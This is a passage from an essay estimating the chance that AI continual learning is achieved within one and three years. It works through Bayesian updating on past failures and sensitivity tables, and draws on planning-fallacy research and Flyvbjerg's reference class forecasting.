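Suppose that q starts at 20% and s stays at 50%, as it would if effort doubled every year:

| Failed years so far | Chance that the methods cannot work | Chance of success next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 67% | 17% |
| 5 | 89% | 6% |

After five failures, this forecaster should be close to giving up on the methods. Someone who had expected only a 5% chance of success each year would have much less reason to give up, because five failures would raise q only from 20% to 24%. Davidson found the same pattern for AGI. If the chance that AGI is impossible was 20% in 1956, the failures up to 2020 raise it to 29% for someone who began with a 1% chance of success per year, and to 67% for someone who began with 10%. People who confidently predict a breakthrough every year should therefore lose faith in their methods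 faster than sceptics, though in public they often postpone the predicted date instead.

A new method justifies lowering q again, since the failures of older methods are only weak evidence against it. On-policy self-distillation may justify this for continual learning. But a forecaster who starts again from 20% with every new method ignores that the previous five also looked promising.

### Continual learning within one and three years

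We can now make an estimate for the strict threshold, a general-purpose model in public use that learns new skills by changing its weights and keeps its old ones. Because the threshold requires public use, we also need d, the chance that a method found in time becomes a product in time:

chance = (1 − q) × (1 − g^(−λk)) × d

As a central case, take g = 1.5, λ = 0.5, q = 20% and d = 60%. All four are guesses. No company publishes its spending on continual learning, and g should also include research done by AI systems, which is even harder to measure. The table changes one input at a time:

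| Inputs | Within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 9% | 22% |
| Effort grows by 20% a year (g = 1.2) | 4% | 11% |
| Effort triples every year (g = 3) | 20% | 39% |
| Strongly diminishing returns (λ = 0.25) | 5% | 13% |
| No diminishing returns (λ = 1) | 16% | 34% |
| Even odds that present methods cannot work (q = 50%) | 6% | 14% |
| Present methods can certainly work (q = 0) | 11% | 27% |
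| A product is unlikely to follow in time (d = 30%) | 4% | 11% |
| A product is very likely to follow in time (d = 90%) | 13% | 33% |
| All four unfavourable values | 0.7% | 2% |
| All four favourable values | 60% | 87% |

A range of 2% to 87% is too wide to be a forecast, but it is useful for judging other people's forecasts. Someone who gives a 60% chance of a solution within a year has to accept assumptions close to those in the last row, where effort triples, none of it is wasted, the methods certainly work and a product almost always follows. The value of a solution is weak grounds for assuming all of this. A sceptic who puts the three-year chance at 2% has to assume that every input is unfavourable, which is just as hard to defend.

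The inputs may also be correlated. If AI systems take over much of the research, effort will grow faster and products may follow sooner. Such correlation would make both extremes more likely than if the inputs were independent.

### The planning fallacy

People tend to choose inputs like these by imagining how the work will go, and they usually imagine it going well. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, the tendency to believe that one's own project will run to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were nearing the end of their theses when they would submit them. On average they predicted 34 days and took 55.5, or 1.6 times as long. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted, and fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted "if everything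 went as poorly as it possibly could".

The true ratio is higher because the averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters after the survey, when the researchers stopped keeping records. The predictions were still informative, since students who expected to take longer usually did.

In another experiment, Buehler and his colleagues asked students to describe how a short computer assignment might go if it went like their earlier ones. This almost eliminated the average bias, but individual predictions still missed by about 1.9 days, no better than those of students who weren't asked to do this. Correcting AI forecasts for optimism could likewise make them right on average while leaving any particular date as unreliable as before.

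### Choosing what to compare with

Reference class forecasting is a more systematic remedy. As Flyvbjerg (2006) describes it in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, the forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds out how their results were distributed, and then places the new project in that distribution.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned the value of checking how similar projects had gone from a team he had joined to write a school curriculum in Israel. The team predicted it would need between 18 and 30 months. Someone then asked its curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken between seven and ten years. He had known this when he made his own optimistic prediction. The team carried on and took eight years, 3.2 to 5.3 times as long as predicted, and schools hardly used the curriculum.

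Since 2004 the British government has applied the method to transport budgets. Planners who will accept a 50% risk of overspending on a rail project must add 40% to its estimated cost, and those who will accept only a 20% risk must add 57%. Flyvbjerg thinks planners should use a smaller increase only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than the planners of the earlier projects did.

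For AI, people disagree about which reference class to use. Flyvbjerg wants a class broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be truly comparable, and admits that this is harder for unfamiliar technologies. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes the choice as "both art and science". Someone forecasting whether continual learning will be solved next year could use notable mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians resolved about 1 in 170 of these each year, according to figures that Davidson cites, which gives an estimate of 0.6%. The forecaster could instead use the one-year predictions in the State of AI Report and estimate 48%, the share that came true.

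Neither class fits continual learning well. It isn't a single theorem, and the report's predictions include many easy ones. The rate for conjectures also comes from a time when people did mathematics without AI, so it would have been a poor guide to the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Even a large, well-documented class can mislead if the cause of success has changed. Davidson addresses this by using several classes and giving more weight to the more relevant ones. That still takes judgement, but it prevents a forecaster from quietly picking the class that supports their view.

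### Questions that most change the estimate

These questions help to decide which past cases are comparable and which inputs to use:

1. Can a computer check a solution cheaply and reliably? A yes should raise the estimate considerably, judging by the progress in coding and mathematics. The size of the effect is conjecture, because those fields have other advantages too.

2. Is there a steady trend towards the threshold? If so, Davidson recommends extrapolating it instead of counting trials, as people do for the number of transistors on a chip. This advice has the best evidence on the list, since the forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat simple trend extrapolation. But a trend in benchmark scores predicts benchmark scores, not a product, and continual learning has no agreed measure to extrapolate.

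3. Does a working prototype exist? A prototype is good evidence that the method can work, so it should lower q. It is much weaker evidence that a product will follow soon, as the 12 years between Google's prototype and Waymo's San Francisco service show. If nobody has even a prototype, a dependable product within a year is very unlikely. The evidence for all this comes from a few well-known technologies.

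4. How many errors will users accept? Air Force analysts found rough translations useful in 1970, but a taxi passenger can't accept a car that is roughly safe. Rarer faults take more testing to find, but how much simulators and AI systems can shorten that testing is conjecture.

5. Would a workaround satisfy most buyers? If good notes are enough for most office work, effort on real continual learning may grow more slowly than its total value suggests. This is conjecture, because nobody has published figures on how much more customers would pay for the real thing.

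6. Does the speaker gain by promising? Flyvbjerg reports that rail projects cost 45% more than forecast on average, and that cost forecasts for transport projects had not improved in 70 years. Honest random errors would be too low about as often as too high. He blames optimism and also deliberate misrepresentation by promoters who are competing for funds. AI companies compete for funds too, but commentators with nothing to sell have made equally bad predictions, so it is conjecture that money makes AI forecasts worse. Flyvbjerg wants promoters to bear the risk of their own forecasts. A listener can apply a small version of this by asking the speaker to name a threshold and a date, and then to bet on them.
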